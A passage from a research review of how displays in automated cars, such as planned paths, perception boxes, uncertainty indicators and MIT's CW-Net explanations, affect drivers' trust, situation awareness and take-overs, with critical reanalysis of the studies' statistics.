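| Boxes | 0.840 | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.638 | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.409 | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

All three indirect effects were significant and none of the direct effects were. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays improved take-overs mainly by making drivers more aware.

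Adding the direct and indirect effects, which the paper doesn't do, suggests that the planned path's indirect benefit and direct harm almost exactly cancel out. The effects are roughly in standard deviations of an underlying tendency to avoid a collision, so if 85% of drivers without a display avoided one, about 93% would do so with boxes, 89% with both displays and 85% with the path alone. These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the path's direct effect runs from −0.998 to 0.313, so that effect could be substantially helpful or harmful.

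Even the indirect effects are questionable, because drivers rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended. A driver who has just braked in time for a pedestrian will probably report having understood the situation better than one who has just hit a pedestrian. Success may therefore have raised the awareness ratings, rather than awareness leading to success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

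Lighting could also have produced part of the link between awareness and successful takeovers. Drivers reported less awareness and took over successfully less often at night, and the mediation model, as described, doesn't include lighting. (The paper's discussion says awareness was higher at night, which contradicts its results.) Random assignment makes it reasonable to credit the displays with differences in awareness, but awareness wasn't randomly assigned, so its link to takeovers may not be causal.

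A better test would be to pause the simulator a few seconds before the collision, at a moment the driver can't predict, and ask the driver what is on the road and where the car is heading.

### The missing trials

Forty-eight drivers with six failures each should give 288 trials, but the summary of results covers only 218. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the other 70 are missing. Several of their regressions have around 238 degrees of freedom, which would fit all 288 trials, so perhaps the summary leaves out trials that the regressions include.

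One possible reason is poor recordings, since the researchers also measured brain and muscle activity. Another is that drivers sometimes took over at the wrong time. The researchers classified any take-over outside the roughly ten-second window around a hazard as an error, but did not report how many occurred.

The 70 missing trials matter because they are almost a quarter of the total. The true success rate could be anywhere from 65%, if drivers failed in all 70, to 89%, if they succeeded in all. The comparison between displays could also change if one group lost more trials than another.

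Without the number of mistaken take-overs, the experiment gives only a hit rate, and a display that made drivers nervous enough to brake at every junction would look excellent. Decision accuracy and the sensitivity measure d′ can't be calculated from hits alone.

### Trust in a car that kept failing

Higher trust in a car that has just missed a pedestrian looks like overtrust, though Wang and colleagues' data allow other explanations. Such overtrust would be expected if a planned path reassures people whatever it shows, which is the first of the ways calibration can fail.

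Drivers had watched the car drive with a correct path for several minutes before most failures, so their ratings may have reflected the whole drive rather than just its last ten seconds. They may also have been rating the car and its display together. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian but shows its planned path running through her is easier to supervise than one that fails to detect her and shows nothing, so it could deserve somewhat more trust when supervised, even though it drives no better.

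The researchers would need ratings taken after stretches of correct driving to choose between these explanations, but they don't report any. Without those ratings, nobody can calculate trust sensitivity. Ratings from the laboratory rides in which the automation drove correctly can't replace them, because those rides used different people, vehicles and questionnaires.

One comparison in the experiment suggests that trust didn't closely follow the car's competence. Drivers trusted the car 8.2 points more after it missed a hazard in plain view than after it missed a hidden one, although failing to detect a visible pedestrian is, if anything, the worse fault. Drivers handled the visible hazards better, so their ratings may partly have reflected how well the event turned out.

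The content of the questionnaire makes high trust scores more worrying. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapted what appears to be the same questionnaire. One item in the adapted version is "Rather than monitoring the driving environment, I could focus on other activities confidently." If Wang and colleagues' drivers answered a similar item, some of their extra trust was agreement that they could stop monitoring the road, which a Level 2 driver must not do. Display type had no significant effect on how safe the drivers felt, which also suggests that the trust score measured more than confidence in avoiding a crash.

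### Faster take-overs with a head-up display

Other simulator experiments give more direct evidence that displays can help drivers catch failures. In *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler, 2022), 52 people supervised a partially automated car in a city. Each person experienced one malfunction in the car's speed control and one in its steering, and the car issued no take-over request for either. Drivers with the head-up display took over faster, crashed less often and trusted the car more than drivers with a conventional display.

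So a display can raise trust and improve interventions in the same experiment. The extra trust evidently didn't stop these drivers from intervening, perhaps because the display made it easier to see when they had to. They also looked less at the instrument cluster, which may have left them more time to watch the road.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of showing the planned path. The abstract describes the graphics only as driving-related information placed where the driver needs it. Many drivers crashed whichever display they used, and Feierle and colleagues conclude that partially automated city driving needs a further safeguard. Among drivers who avoided a crash, the display made no difference to how well they handled the car afterwards.

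Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, tested the path more specifically. Wang and colleagues report that projecting the path improved drivers' responses to silent failures. *Walking the Line*, which appears to be an early description of the same project, describes a comparison between drivers who saw the planned route and drivers who didn't. Swain and colleagues' photo experiment lacked this comparison.

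These findings don't necessarily conflict with Wang and colleagues' near-zero estimate for the path, because that estimate is very imprecise. The kind of failure could also matter, since a bad path is harder to recognise when the hazard is hidden.

### How trust falls and recovers

Trust usually falls after a malfunction, but it can recover within minutes. Kraus, Scholz and colleagues measured this in two simulator experiments at Ulm University, published online in 2019 as *The more you know*. Participants rode in a Level 3 car on a motorway while playing a game on a tablet, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of several overtaking manoeuvres.

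When it malfunctioned, the car gave a visual and audible signal, indicated right, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. In the first experiment, with 31 people, average trust among those who experienced the malfunction fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. By the end of the main drive, their trust had reached 5.99, slightly above the 5.72 among people whose car had never malfunctioned.

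This recovery is hard to describe as calibration, because the whole route was 23 miles long and a car that broke down every 23 miles would be close to useless. However, the car handled its fault safely, and participants may have trusted it to do so again.

A correct request to take over, which is part of normal operation in a Level 3 car, seems to have damaged trust for longer. Trust among people who had seen no malfunction fell from 5.72 to 5.12 after a second take-over request late in the first experiment. It was 5.02 at the final rating, after the automation had resumed driving, but that rating used a longer version of the trust questionnaire, which may account for some of the difference.

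The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether advance information changes the fall in trust. Some participants learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors and make the car stop, and they experienced such a stop during practice. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

| | Before | Just after | Later |
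|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, no detailed information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, detailed information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| No malfunction, no detailed information | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| No malfunction, detailed information | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

Trust fell by 0.47 points among people without the detailed information and by 0.08 among people with it. The drop was significant only in the uninformed group, but Kraus and colleagues didn't test whether the two drops differed from each other. The groups had 11 and 12 people, so the drops could easily have differed by chance.

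The rating just after the malfunction also used the longer questionnaire, while the earlier and later ratings used the shorter one. Comparison with the groups that had no malfunction roughly corrects for this difference. Relative to those groups, the malfunction lowered trust by 0.58 points without detailed information and raised it by 0.04 points with detailed information, so the change of questionnaire probably doesn't explain the pattern.

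The informed group had both an explanation and practice, so either could have protected their trust. In the first experiment, everyone had practised a malfunction without learning its cause, and trust still fell by 0.63 points when another happened. This suggests that the explanation mattered more than the practice, although comparing separate experiments is risky.

Before the main drive, average trust was 5.19 among people with the detailed information and 5.33 among those without it, a difference that wasn't significant. People who know that a car can fail should be less shocked when it does, but they should also trust it less beforehand. The information may therefore have made trust more stable without making it more accurate. A planned path that reveals a failure a few seconds early could have the same effect by making the failure less surprising.

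Trust is less resilient when failures are repeated. Correa-Jullian and colleagues had drivers complete four short simulated drives. In each drive, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and in two of them it gave a warning. The 50 drivers with valid sessions trusted automated driving significantly less after the drives than before, particularly its reliability and its ability to handle complex situations. Whether the car gave a warning affected the ratings after each drive more than the amount of traffic did.

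Unlike the drivers at Ulm, these drivers never had a long period of correct driving after a failure. Wang and colleagues' drivers also met one failure after another, but without trust ratings from before the experiment, we cannot tell whether their trust fell. Showing the planned path may have slowed a decline in trust instead of raising trust.

### When the spoken information is unreliable

A display can fail with the car or independently of it. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, studied inaccurate information in a Level 3 simulator. A small humanoid robot told 30 drivers about events such as fog and roadworks and asked them to take over. It gave half of the drivers only accurate information, while a third of the information it gave the other half was wrong. On the first drive, the robot explained what was happening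 and why. On the second, it gave the reasons only if the driver asked for more information.

Drivers who heard inaccurate information noticed the mistakes. They rated the system's accuracy at 4.87 out of 7, compared with 5.73 in the other group, but their trust ratings were not significantly lower. In *What Did My Car Say?*, by contrast, wrong explanations sharply reduced people's comfort with relying on the car. Participants in that study compared correct and incorrect explanations of the same event, which makes mistakes much more noticeable than hearing only one kind.

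Taylor and colleagues also treated obeying a take-over request as a sign of trust. When the robot gave reasons only on request, drivers who heard inaccurate information obeyed significantly less often (p = 0.035). When it always gave reasons, inaccurate information made no significant difference. The researchers infer that full explanations made drivers trust an unreliable robot too much.

Nine refusals in 240 requests are weak evidence for that conclusion. The published statistics are consistent with four of the 15 drivers in the inaccurate group and none in the accurate group refusing once when reasons were given on request. With full explanations, the counts would be three drivers in the inaccurate group and two in the accurate group. An exact test comparing four drivers with none gives a p-value of about 0.10. All drivers also heard the full explanations first, so the difference between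 the two drives could reflect practice or growing impatience with a robot that kept making mistakes.

Obeying a takeover request is an unclear sign of trust. A driver who takes over when asked trusts the warning, but she may take over because she doesn't trust the car to manage without her. Refusing was also safe in this simulator, because the car avoided the obstacle by itself.

The clearest behavioural result is that drivers took 2.45 seconds to take over when the information was unreliable and 1.54 seconds when it was accurate. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the slower drivers were checking the road before acting. Checking is sensible when a third of the information is wrong, but at 100 kilometres per hour the car travels another 25 metres in the extra time. An unreliable planned path could cause a similar delay, since a driver who has seen it flicker for no reason may wait to see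 whether it corrects itself.

### Displaying uncertainty instead of a plan

Instead of showing what the car will do, a display can show how likely the automation is to cope. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, found that drivers who saw such a display trusted the car less but took over faster when necessary.

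Drivers can react faster without trusting the automation less. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, found that an uncertainty symbol gave drivers more time before a collision when the automation failed, and that drivers rated their trust higher. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, displayed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number. Take-overs became safer, but drivers' workload increased and the display interfered with their other task.

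Together with the head-up display experiment, these results show that the direction of the change in trust is a poor guide to whether a display works. Displays that improved drivers' reactions raised trust in two of the experiments but lowered it in Helldin and colleagues' experiment.

Silent failures are an important weakness of uncertainty displays, which can only show uncertainty that the software detects. If the software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky with high confidence, the display will show that all is well. A planned path can expose even a confident mistake, provided that the driver sees the lorry and notices that the path runs into it. Comparing the path with the road takes more work from the driver, whereas a rising uncertainty level can prompt her to look up. The two displays could therefore complement each other.

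A display of the automation's limits can also make drivers less attentive. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, tested this at the University of Toronto with 24 experienced and 24 novice drivers. The car kept its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and drivers could do a word-matching task on a touchscreen. One group saw only whether the automation was on. The second also saw whether the automation could handle the current situation, and received a take-over request when it couldn't. The third had all of this plus information about the surrounding traffic.

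The researchers recorded whether drivers anticipated conflicts, meaning that they acted or prepared to act before a conflict developed. For example, a car merging in front of the vehicle ahead is a clue that the vehicle ahead may soon brake. Drivers whose display showed the automation's capability anticipated conflicts less often than drivers with the basic display, and paid less attention to such clues. Drivers whose display also showed traffic information anticipated conflicts more often than either of the other groups.

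Yet when drivers had to intervene, those with the capability display kept a safer minimum gap than those with the basic display. The take-over request presumably compensated for their reduced attention. Drivers with traffic information kept the safest gap.

This is reassuring only if the request arrives. If the automation fails silently, drivers who have learned to wait for a request could do worse than drivers who never had one. He and colleagues included four situations in which drivers had to act and four in which the automation could cope, so they could also detect unnecessary interventions. Omitting the request from one event late in the experiment would show whether the traffic information keeps drivers attentive enough to manage without one.

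## Real vehicles on test tracks, public roads and in service

In tests on a private track, a robotaxi stopped for a cyclist every time because an emergency braking system intervened. The planning software had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The safety driver had assumed that the car stopped because it had detected the cyclist, and discovered the real cause with the help of CW-Net, which displays the planner's reasons for acting.

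The car in this case actually drove itself, which is unusual in this research. In the other two studies of displays in real vehicles, either a human drove or the car followed a programmed route. Those two studies measured trust, but their results differed. In the road study, showing what the car perceived raised trust. On a test track, riders who saw the planned path reported the lowest trust, although a stricter analysis didn't confirm the difference.

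### A planner that has to act on readable concepts

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, September 2026) introduced CW-Net, or concept-wrapper network. Researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional designed it for neural-network planners, which turn sensor data into an internal summary of the scene and use that summary to choose a trajectory. The summary consists of numbers that people can't interpret, so a driver can't look at it to find out why the car braked.

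CW-Net sits in the middle of the planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, it works as follows:

1. The first part of the planner summarises the scene as before.
2. CW-Net translates the summary into concepts that people can read, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner has to use these concepts when it chooses the trajectory.
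4. The car displays the concepts in real time, while it follows the trajectory.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to copy the driving decisions of existing planners, so that adding the concepts wouldn't make the car drive worse. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%. Tomov works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors.

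The third step makes the explanation more than a plausible story. A separate program that watched the car and described its actions might report "stopping for a pedestrian" whenever the car stopped near one, because that is usually the reason. Editing that program's output would not change how the car drives, whereas editing the concepts inside CW-Net should, because the planner acts on them. The researchers call explanations like CW-Net's causally faithful.

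This guarantee applies only when the concepts feed into the decision. In one of the preprint's three test cases, which involved parked cars, Kenny and colleagues displayed the concepts without using them to steer the car.

The concept names could also mislead. A concept trained to mean "close to cyclist" might also respond to someone pushing a pram, and the car would then act on it under the wrong label. Training on many labelled scenes makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

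### The phantom vehicle and the ignored cyclist

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers took the cone away. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Tomov attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's training data.

Removing the cone was enough to disprove the driver's theory without the display. The display provided a better theory, which engineers would otherwise have taken some time to find.

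"Approaching stopped vehicle" accurately described what the planner was responding to, even though there was no stopped vehicle on the road. A passenger who saw this message on an empty road would probably trust the car less, as people did when they heard wrong explanations of good driving in *What Did My Car Say?* Here the loss of trust would be justified, because the mistake was in the driving software.

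The two accounts of the cyclist case differ slightly. MIT News reports that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. Tomov writes that the vehicle did detect the cyclist, but that the experimental planner didn't take the cyclist into account in its decisions. Both can be true if another part of the vehicle's software detected the cyclist and the planner didn't use that information.

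If so, a perception display would have made the driver's mistake worse. It would have drawn a correct box around the cyclist just before the car stopped, which would have looked like proof that the car stopped because it had detected the cyclist. A display of the planned path could have exposed the problem, but only if the path came from the planner, because the driver would then have seen it run through the cyclist. A path showing the car's final motion, including the emergency braking, would have stopped short of the cyclist and hidden the problem.

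The case also shows a limit of CW-Net, which doesn't explain braking by the backup system that stopped the car in the cyclist case. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking and the car can report which one, but that doesn't hold here. The display could show only that the planner wasn't acting on the cyclist, and Tomov credits follow-up analyses with confirming that the backup had stopped the car. An experienced safety driver knows that such a backup exists, but a passenger who saw the car stop for a cyclist that the display didn't mention might conclude that the display was broken.

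### Predicting the car instead of rating trust

CW-Net's main outcome is how well people understand and predict the car, not how much they trust it. In the cyclist case, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist after seeing the display. This looks like a justified fall in trust, but it is an observation of one person's behaviour. The researchers hope the method will build appropriate trust in the longer term, but have not yet shown that it does.

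The track evidence consists of three cases, which show that such a display can correct a driver's mistaken belief but not how often it would. For larger numbers, the researchers went online. In the preprint's online study, 120 people rated how far they agreed with the safety driver's first, mistaken explanation of the car's behaviour. MIT News describes larger online studies based on real driving situations from Las Vegas, in which the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict what the car would do. (Tomov also mentions tests on public roads around Las Vegas, but the preprint places all the tests with the car on a closed course or a private lot.)

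A display that made people doubt every explanation would lower their agreement with wrong ones, even if it didn't help them understand the car. To rule this out, researchers need to include cases in which the driver's first guess was right and check that people with the display still accept it.

Correct predictions don't guarantee a correct understanding either. A driver who thinks the planner responds to cyclists and a driver who knows about the emergency brake will both predict that the car stops. Their predictions should differ when emergency braking might not be enough, for example when the car is going faster or the cyclist swerves in front of it at the last moment. These are also the situations where a driver most needs to understand the car correctly, so they would make the best test questions.

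Even so, how well drivers can predict the car's behaviour is probably a better guide to safety than how much they trust it. MIT News suggests that a driver who expects the car to brake late can slow down early or take over. No one can work out when to do so from a trust rating of 4 out of 7.

### Showing what the car perceives on the road

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) took passengers out in actual vehicles and tested two displays in mixed reality, which combines computer graphics with a view of the real surroundings. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that took part in the study, describes the first as a perception display that picked out objects such as buses, bicycles and pedestrians. The second was an "attention" display, a heat map of dangerous areas produced by a neural network trained on car crash data.

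Passengers saw one kind of display or both, either all the time or only when there was a risk. That makes six combinations, and the study had seven conditions in total. The perception display improved ratings of trust, safety, usability and situation awareness without adding to mental effort. MIT CSAIL reports that showing it continuously also reduced anxiety. Showing both displays worked better when they appeared only occasionally, which suggests that a constant heat map on top of coloured objects was too much to take in.

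None of the graphics showed a planned manoeuvre, so the study didn't test whether showing a path would have helped. Its results conflict with Ma and colleagues' experiment in the parked van, where showing what the car had detected made almost no difference to trust until the planned action was added. Passengers on a real road may care more about whether the car has detected a bus, because the bus could hit them. The two studies also used different graphics and questions, which could explain the conflict just as well.

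In a later summary of this research, *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, Kim and Kim (2025) conclude that passengers need to know what the vehicle is doing rather than why. The comparison between the two displays only weakly supports this, because the heat map marked places that resembled the scenes of past crashes and didn't give the reason for a manoeuvre. It couldn't have given the real reason, because the researchers used a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden human chooses the manoeuvres and drives while passengers believe that the car is driving itself.

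The hidden driver also makes it hard to say whether the extra trust was justified. Passengers came to trust a combination of human driving and computer graphics that isn't intended for sale. The software behind the graphics detected objects but didn't steer, so its accuracy had no effect on the ride.

### Planned paths and sounds on a test track

A Virginia Tech study addressed planned manoeuvres more directly. Basantis (2019), in *Assessing Alternate Approaches for Conveying Automated Vehicle "Intentions"*, put pairs of riders in the back of a converted Cadillac with nobody in the driver's seat. The car had no sensors for detecting obstacles and followed stored GPS coordinates around a test track at up to 35 miles per hour. The researchers had programmed the displays to match the events they staged, such as a pedestrian crossing, a work zone and a passenger pick-up.

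One group of riders had a screen on the headrest in front of them that showed the planned path, pedestrians and work zones. A second group heard tones when the car started, stopped, accelerated, slowed down or detected a hazard. A third group had both, and a fourth had neither. Everyone took a first ride with the displays switched off, then four more ordinary rides, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each ride.

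Riders with the screen alone reported the lowest trust, lower than riders with no display, and riders with the tones reported the highest. The difference between the tones and the screen was significant (p = 0.002) in an analysis that treated every rating as independent. But each group had only eight people, who each gave several ratings. When Basantis used a model that accounted for the repeated ratings, display type was no longer significant. Only scenario type was significant, with riders reporting less trust in the work zone than at the pedestrian crossing.

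Basantis argues that the simpler analysis still reveals important trends. She also compared each rider's ratings over the session by adding up the changes from one ride to the next, which gives the fifth rating minus the first. Since the displays were off during the first ride, this compares each rider's trust with a display to their trust without one.

| | No display | Screen | Tones | Screen and tones |
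|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riders | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Trust rose | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Trust stayed the same | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Trust fell | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The pattern again favours the tones over the screen, but groups this small could easily produce it by chance. An exact test of the number of riders whose trust rose (five with the tones, one with the screen) gives a p-value of about 0.12. The best reading is that the screen may have lowered trust and is unlikely to have raised it much.

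The display could plausibly have lowered trust by exposing the car's errors. The car didn't keep precisely to its lane, and riders with a screen could compare the picture with the road. Consistent with this, they complained about the driving in 18 comments, many of them about lane-keeping, while riders who had only the tones made no such comments. However, riders without any display also complained about the driving, so people could evidently notice the faults unaided.

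Some of the errors were in the display. Riders noticed a delay between the picture and the car's position, and one correctly remarked that the timing seemed scripted. The screen could therefore have lowered trust because it worked poorly. A path drawn by a working planner might not have this problem, though it could have others.

Riders rated the tones significantly better than the screen at communicating the planned path (p = 0.04, in the analysis that treated ratings as independent), even though no tone conveyed where the car would turn. Basantis suggests that people liked the tones and rated them highly on everything. If an interface can score well for information it doesn't contain, high ratings for a path display are weak evidence that anyone used the path.

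The briefing before the ride may have mattered more than the display. The researchers had told an earlier group of seven riders without a display that the car wouldn't follow the lane lines exactly, that the steering wheel made a noise and that the track was closed to other traffic. This group trusted the car significantly more than the eight riders who had neither a display nor this information (p = 0.003, again treating ratings as independent). In *The more you know*, trust also held up better after a malfunction among people who had learned in advance what could cause one. But a closed track is a reason to feel safe whatever the car does, so the warning about the car's faults may not explain the higher trust.

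### The pedestrian that the display left out

On the sixth and last ride, the car drove at about 10 miles per hour into an inflatable pedestrian on a remote-controlled base. Neither the screen nor the tones gave any sign of it. Riders had enough time to press a button that would bring the car to a gradual stop.

One of the 37 riders did so (a passage in the thesis gives the total as 39). That rider had the tones and explained afterwards, "I hit the button to try and save him."

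The researchers had usable video of 17 riders' faces in the 20 seconds before the impact.

| | Riders on video | No visible reaction before impact |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 5 | 3 |
| Screen | 6 | 5 |
| Tones | 3 | 0 |
| Screen and tones | 3 | 1 |

Many riders with a screen were looking at it for most of this time and realised what had happened only after the impact. If they relied on the screen to show hazards, they would have assumed that the crossing was empty when it looked empty on the screen. This suggests that a display can be dangerous when it takes attention from the road, but the numbers are too small to establish that. Six of the nine riders with a screen showed no reaction, compared with three of the eight without, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

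Some riders with a screen looked back and forth between it and the road, apparently to check whether the pedestrian was missing from the screen. They were using the display as a supervising driver should and noticed that something was wrong, but they didn't press the button.

Overtrust alone does not explain this. Riders knew they were on a closed track and could see that the pedestrian was a balloon. After the session, some said they had understood the button to be for emergencies inside the car, such as a medical problem. The riders were also passengers with no duty to supervise, whereas the drivers in Wang and colleagues' simulator, who usually took over in time, had the job of watching the road.

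Trust fell sharply after the impact. Basantis reports the fall for all the riders together, so we can't tell whether showing the planned path made trust more sensitive to the car's behaviour. The riders' lower trust was probably more accurate, but it came too late to help the pedestrian.

### What a real ride adds and what safety rules out

People in a real car feel it brake and lean into bends. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a study of what blind and partially sighted passengers need from automated vehicles, points out that most simulators rely mainly on vision and reproduce sound, motion and smell poorly. A simulator therefore leaves out most of what a blind passenger would perceive on a real ride, and a path drawn on the windscreen doesn't help a passenger who can't see it.

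Motion may also determine when sighted passengers want to know what the car is doing. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recorded passengers' requests for explanations on real roads, along with data on the traffic, the vehicle and the passengers' bodies. Data on how the vehicle was driving and on passengers' physical state were especially useful for predicting these requests. This may be because people want an explanation when they feel a jolt. If so, someone watching a video at home would want fewer explanations than they would in a car, or want them at different moments.

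The Virginia Tech car sometimes lost its steering completely or surged forward. A researcher, who sat in the front passenger seat posing as another participant, then had to stop it with a brake pedal hidden in the footwell. If the team could restart the car and the riders were unharmed and willing to go on, the session continued without data from that ride. If a fault ended a session early, the team discarded all the session's data and repeated it with new riders. This was reasonable, but it means the trust ratings come disproportionately from rides in which the car behaved well.

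Researchers can't let a car endanger its passengers to find out whether a display helps. On a test track, they can stage a failure with a soft target at low speed, but riders know or suspect that nobody will get hurt. On a public road, they usually hide a human driver in the car for legal and ethical reasons. TimelyTale describes several ways of hiding the driver, including partitions, screens that show a video of the view ahead, and headsets. The driver is there to prevent the failures that would test whether trust is calibrated.

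A hidden driver can also influence the results. All drivers have to keep to the same style in every session, or passengers with one display will get a smoother ride than passengers with another. Kim, Hwang and colleagues cite an experiment by Pai and colleagues that found no significant differences in passengers' perceptions or behaviour between a hidden driver and real automation. This is reassuring for studies of ordinary driving, but it doesn't apply to failures, because human drivers and neural networks make different mistakes. A person would find it hard, for example, to convincingly imitate a planner that brakes for a vehicle that isn't there.

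CW-Net's tests avoided part of this problem because the researchers deliberately used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, so its flaws didn't have to be scripted. The tests still needed a trained safety driver, a private site and a working emergency brake, so they couldn't show what an ordinary driver would do with the same information.

### Displays in service

Cars on the road have had screens of this kind for years. In 2019, Basantis described Tesla's Autopilot screen as one of the most advanced in production. It showed whether the system was controlling speed and steering, and what the car perceived around it, so by this description it was a perception display. Waymo had put displays in its driverless taxis, but Basantis found no published study of how people used them.

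A screen in a self-driving car has an advantage over those in most experiments because its picture can come from the system that is driving. But a company can also draw a smooth path from a simplified copy of the plan, or show detected objects that the planner ignores. The example of CW-Net's cyclist suggests that manufacturers could usefully check whether the screen would look any different if the planner failed to account for something that another part of the car had detected. If it wouldn't, drivers can't use the screen to catch that kind of failure.

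Surveys ask about automated vehicles in general, so they can't show how a screen affects trust. Basantis cites a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of Americans didn't want to ride in a driverless car, most often because they didn't trust it. But public opinion was favourable in two trials of driverless shuttles, CityMobil2 and CATS. Basantis notes that these shuttles ran on or near university campuses, where people may be more open to new technology. Riding in a shuttle may also have changed people's minds, but the trial results don't show whether a screen had any effect.

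Crashes are no easier to interpret. In the fatal Autopilot crash that Swain and colleagues describe, the driver wasn't paying attention to the road, and nobody can rerun the crash with a different display. To isolate the effect of showing a planned path, a company would have to switch the display on for some users and off for others at random. A robotaxi operator could then compare how often passengers in each group press the stop button or book another ride. A maker of Level 2 cars could compare how often drivers in each group intervene, and how often they should have. Neither company would need to stage failures, because some happen anyway when enough cars are on the road.

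Regulators have concentrated on whether drivers get notice of a manoeuvre. The original text of UN Regulation 171 called for at least three seconds' notice, where possible, of manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, though a supplement has since removed this. Participants in the photo experiment needed more than three seconds, on average, to recognise an unsafe path.

Three seconds' notice is therefore enough to prepare a driver for a lane change, but possibly not enough for the driver to judge whether it is safe. This notice also covers only what the car will do. Tomov, whose company developed CW-Net, expects that technology like it could become a requirement as regulators ask for more transparency. Such a rule would have to specify that the displayed reasons come from the software that makes the decision, and cover the emergency brake as well as the planner.

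## Trust ratings compared with correct decisions in supervising automation

People who trust automation more rely on it only slightly more, and those who rely on it more don't necessarily make better decisions. So if a study shows only that a display raises trust, we know very little about whether drivers will stop a bad manoeuvre. Much of the best evidence on this comes from tasks outside driving, in which people accept or reject a machine's advice and researchers can score every decision.

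### How well trust predicts reliance

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both how much people trusted automation and how much they depended on it, for example by switching it on or following its advice. The average correlation between the two across people was low. Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, which seems to contain an earlier version of the review, gives the average as 0.15. A correlation of 1 would mean that trust predicted dependence perfectly, and 0 that it did not predict it at all. The 25 correlations behind this average range from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight are negative.

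Patton describes the average correlation of 0.15 as weighted, but counting all 25 correlations equally gives roughly the same figure. Weighting them by the number of participants gives about 0.165. About half of that weight comes from one study by Chien and colleagues. Without it, the weighted average falls to 0.10, though the correlation is small in all three calculations.

With a correlation of 0.15, differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If trust and reliance both follow bell-shaped curves and a company picks two of its supervisors at random, the more trusting one will also rely more on the automation about 55% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Measurement noise probably isn't the main reason the correlation is so low. Noisy questionnaires do make correlations look smaller, but if the measures of trust and reliance each had a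 mediocre reliability of 0.7, the corrected correlation would still be only about 0.21.

These figures compare different people, so they don't show whether one supervisor relies more on the automation when she trusts it more. A cautious driver's trust might vary between 2 and 4 and a relaxed driver's between 7 and 9, and each might take over whenever their own trust dips. Trust would then predict each driver's behaviour well, even though average trust and average reliance could be uncorrelated across drivers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people's general tendency to trust hasn't predicted their reliance on AI advice. Its first experiment instead compares the trust people report after one decision with whether they accept the AI's next recommendation, which is closer to what we want to know about a driver.

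Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. When reliability rose, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance on the automation. A display that produces a large difference between trust in safe and unsafe driving may therefore produce a much smaller difference in what drivers do.

Pooling different groups can also give a misleading correlation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, the correlation between trust and agreement with the AI was 0.425 overall. But it was negative in each of the three groups the paper lists: −0.35 among people who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, −0.17 among those who saw an explanation of its verdict, and −0.35 among those who saw no explanation. This can happen if groups that trusted the AI more on average also agreed with it more. But if these three groups were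 the whole sample, differences between them would have to account for about half the variation in both trust and agreement. That seems implausible, so a mistake in the reported signs may be more likely.

Trust may better predict how closely people watch the automation. Patton's average correlation between trust and monitoring is −0.31, so people who trust automation more tend to check it less. But this average comes from only three correlations, two of them apparently from the same 35 people and the third from six people. The relationship can also change with workload. Patton describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people with a higher workload looked at the automation less and also trusted it less.

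### When ratings change but choices lag behind

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* compared participants' trust ratings with their decisions about taking over. The 42 participants first watched ten videos in which an automated car either always coped or always failed. They then watched 20 more, in which it failed one, four or six times. Each video paused before the car acted, and participants chose whether to take over. They could change their answer after seeing what the car did.

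Participants' trust ratings quickly adjusted to the car's accuracy, whichever set of videos they saw first. But their choices about whether to take over still depended on the first ten videos. Someone whose car had failed ten times in a row could evidently report that it was now doing well and still be quick to take over.

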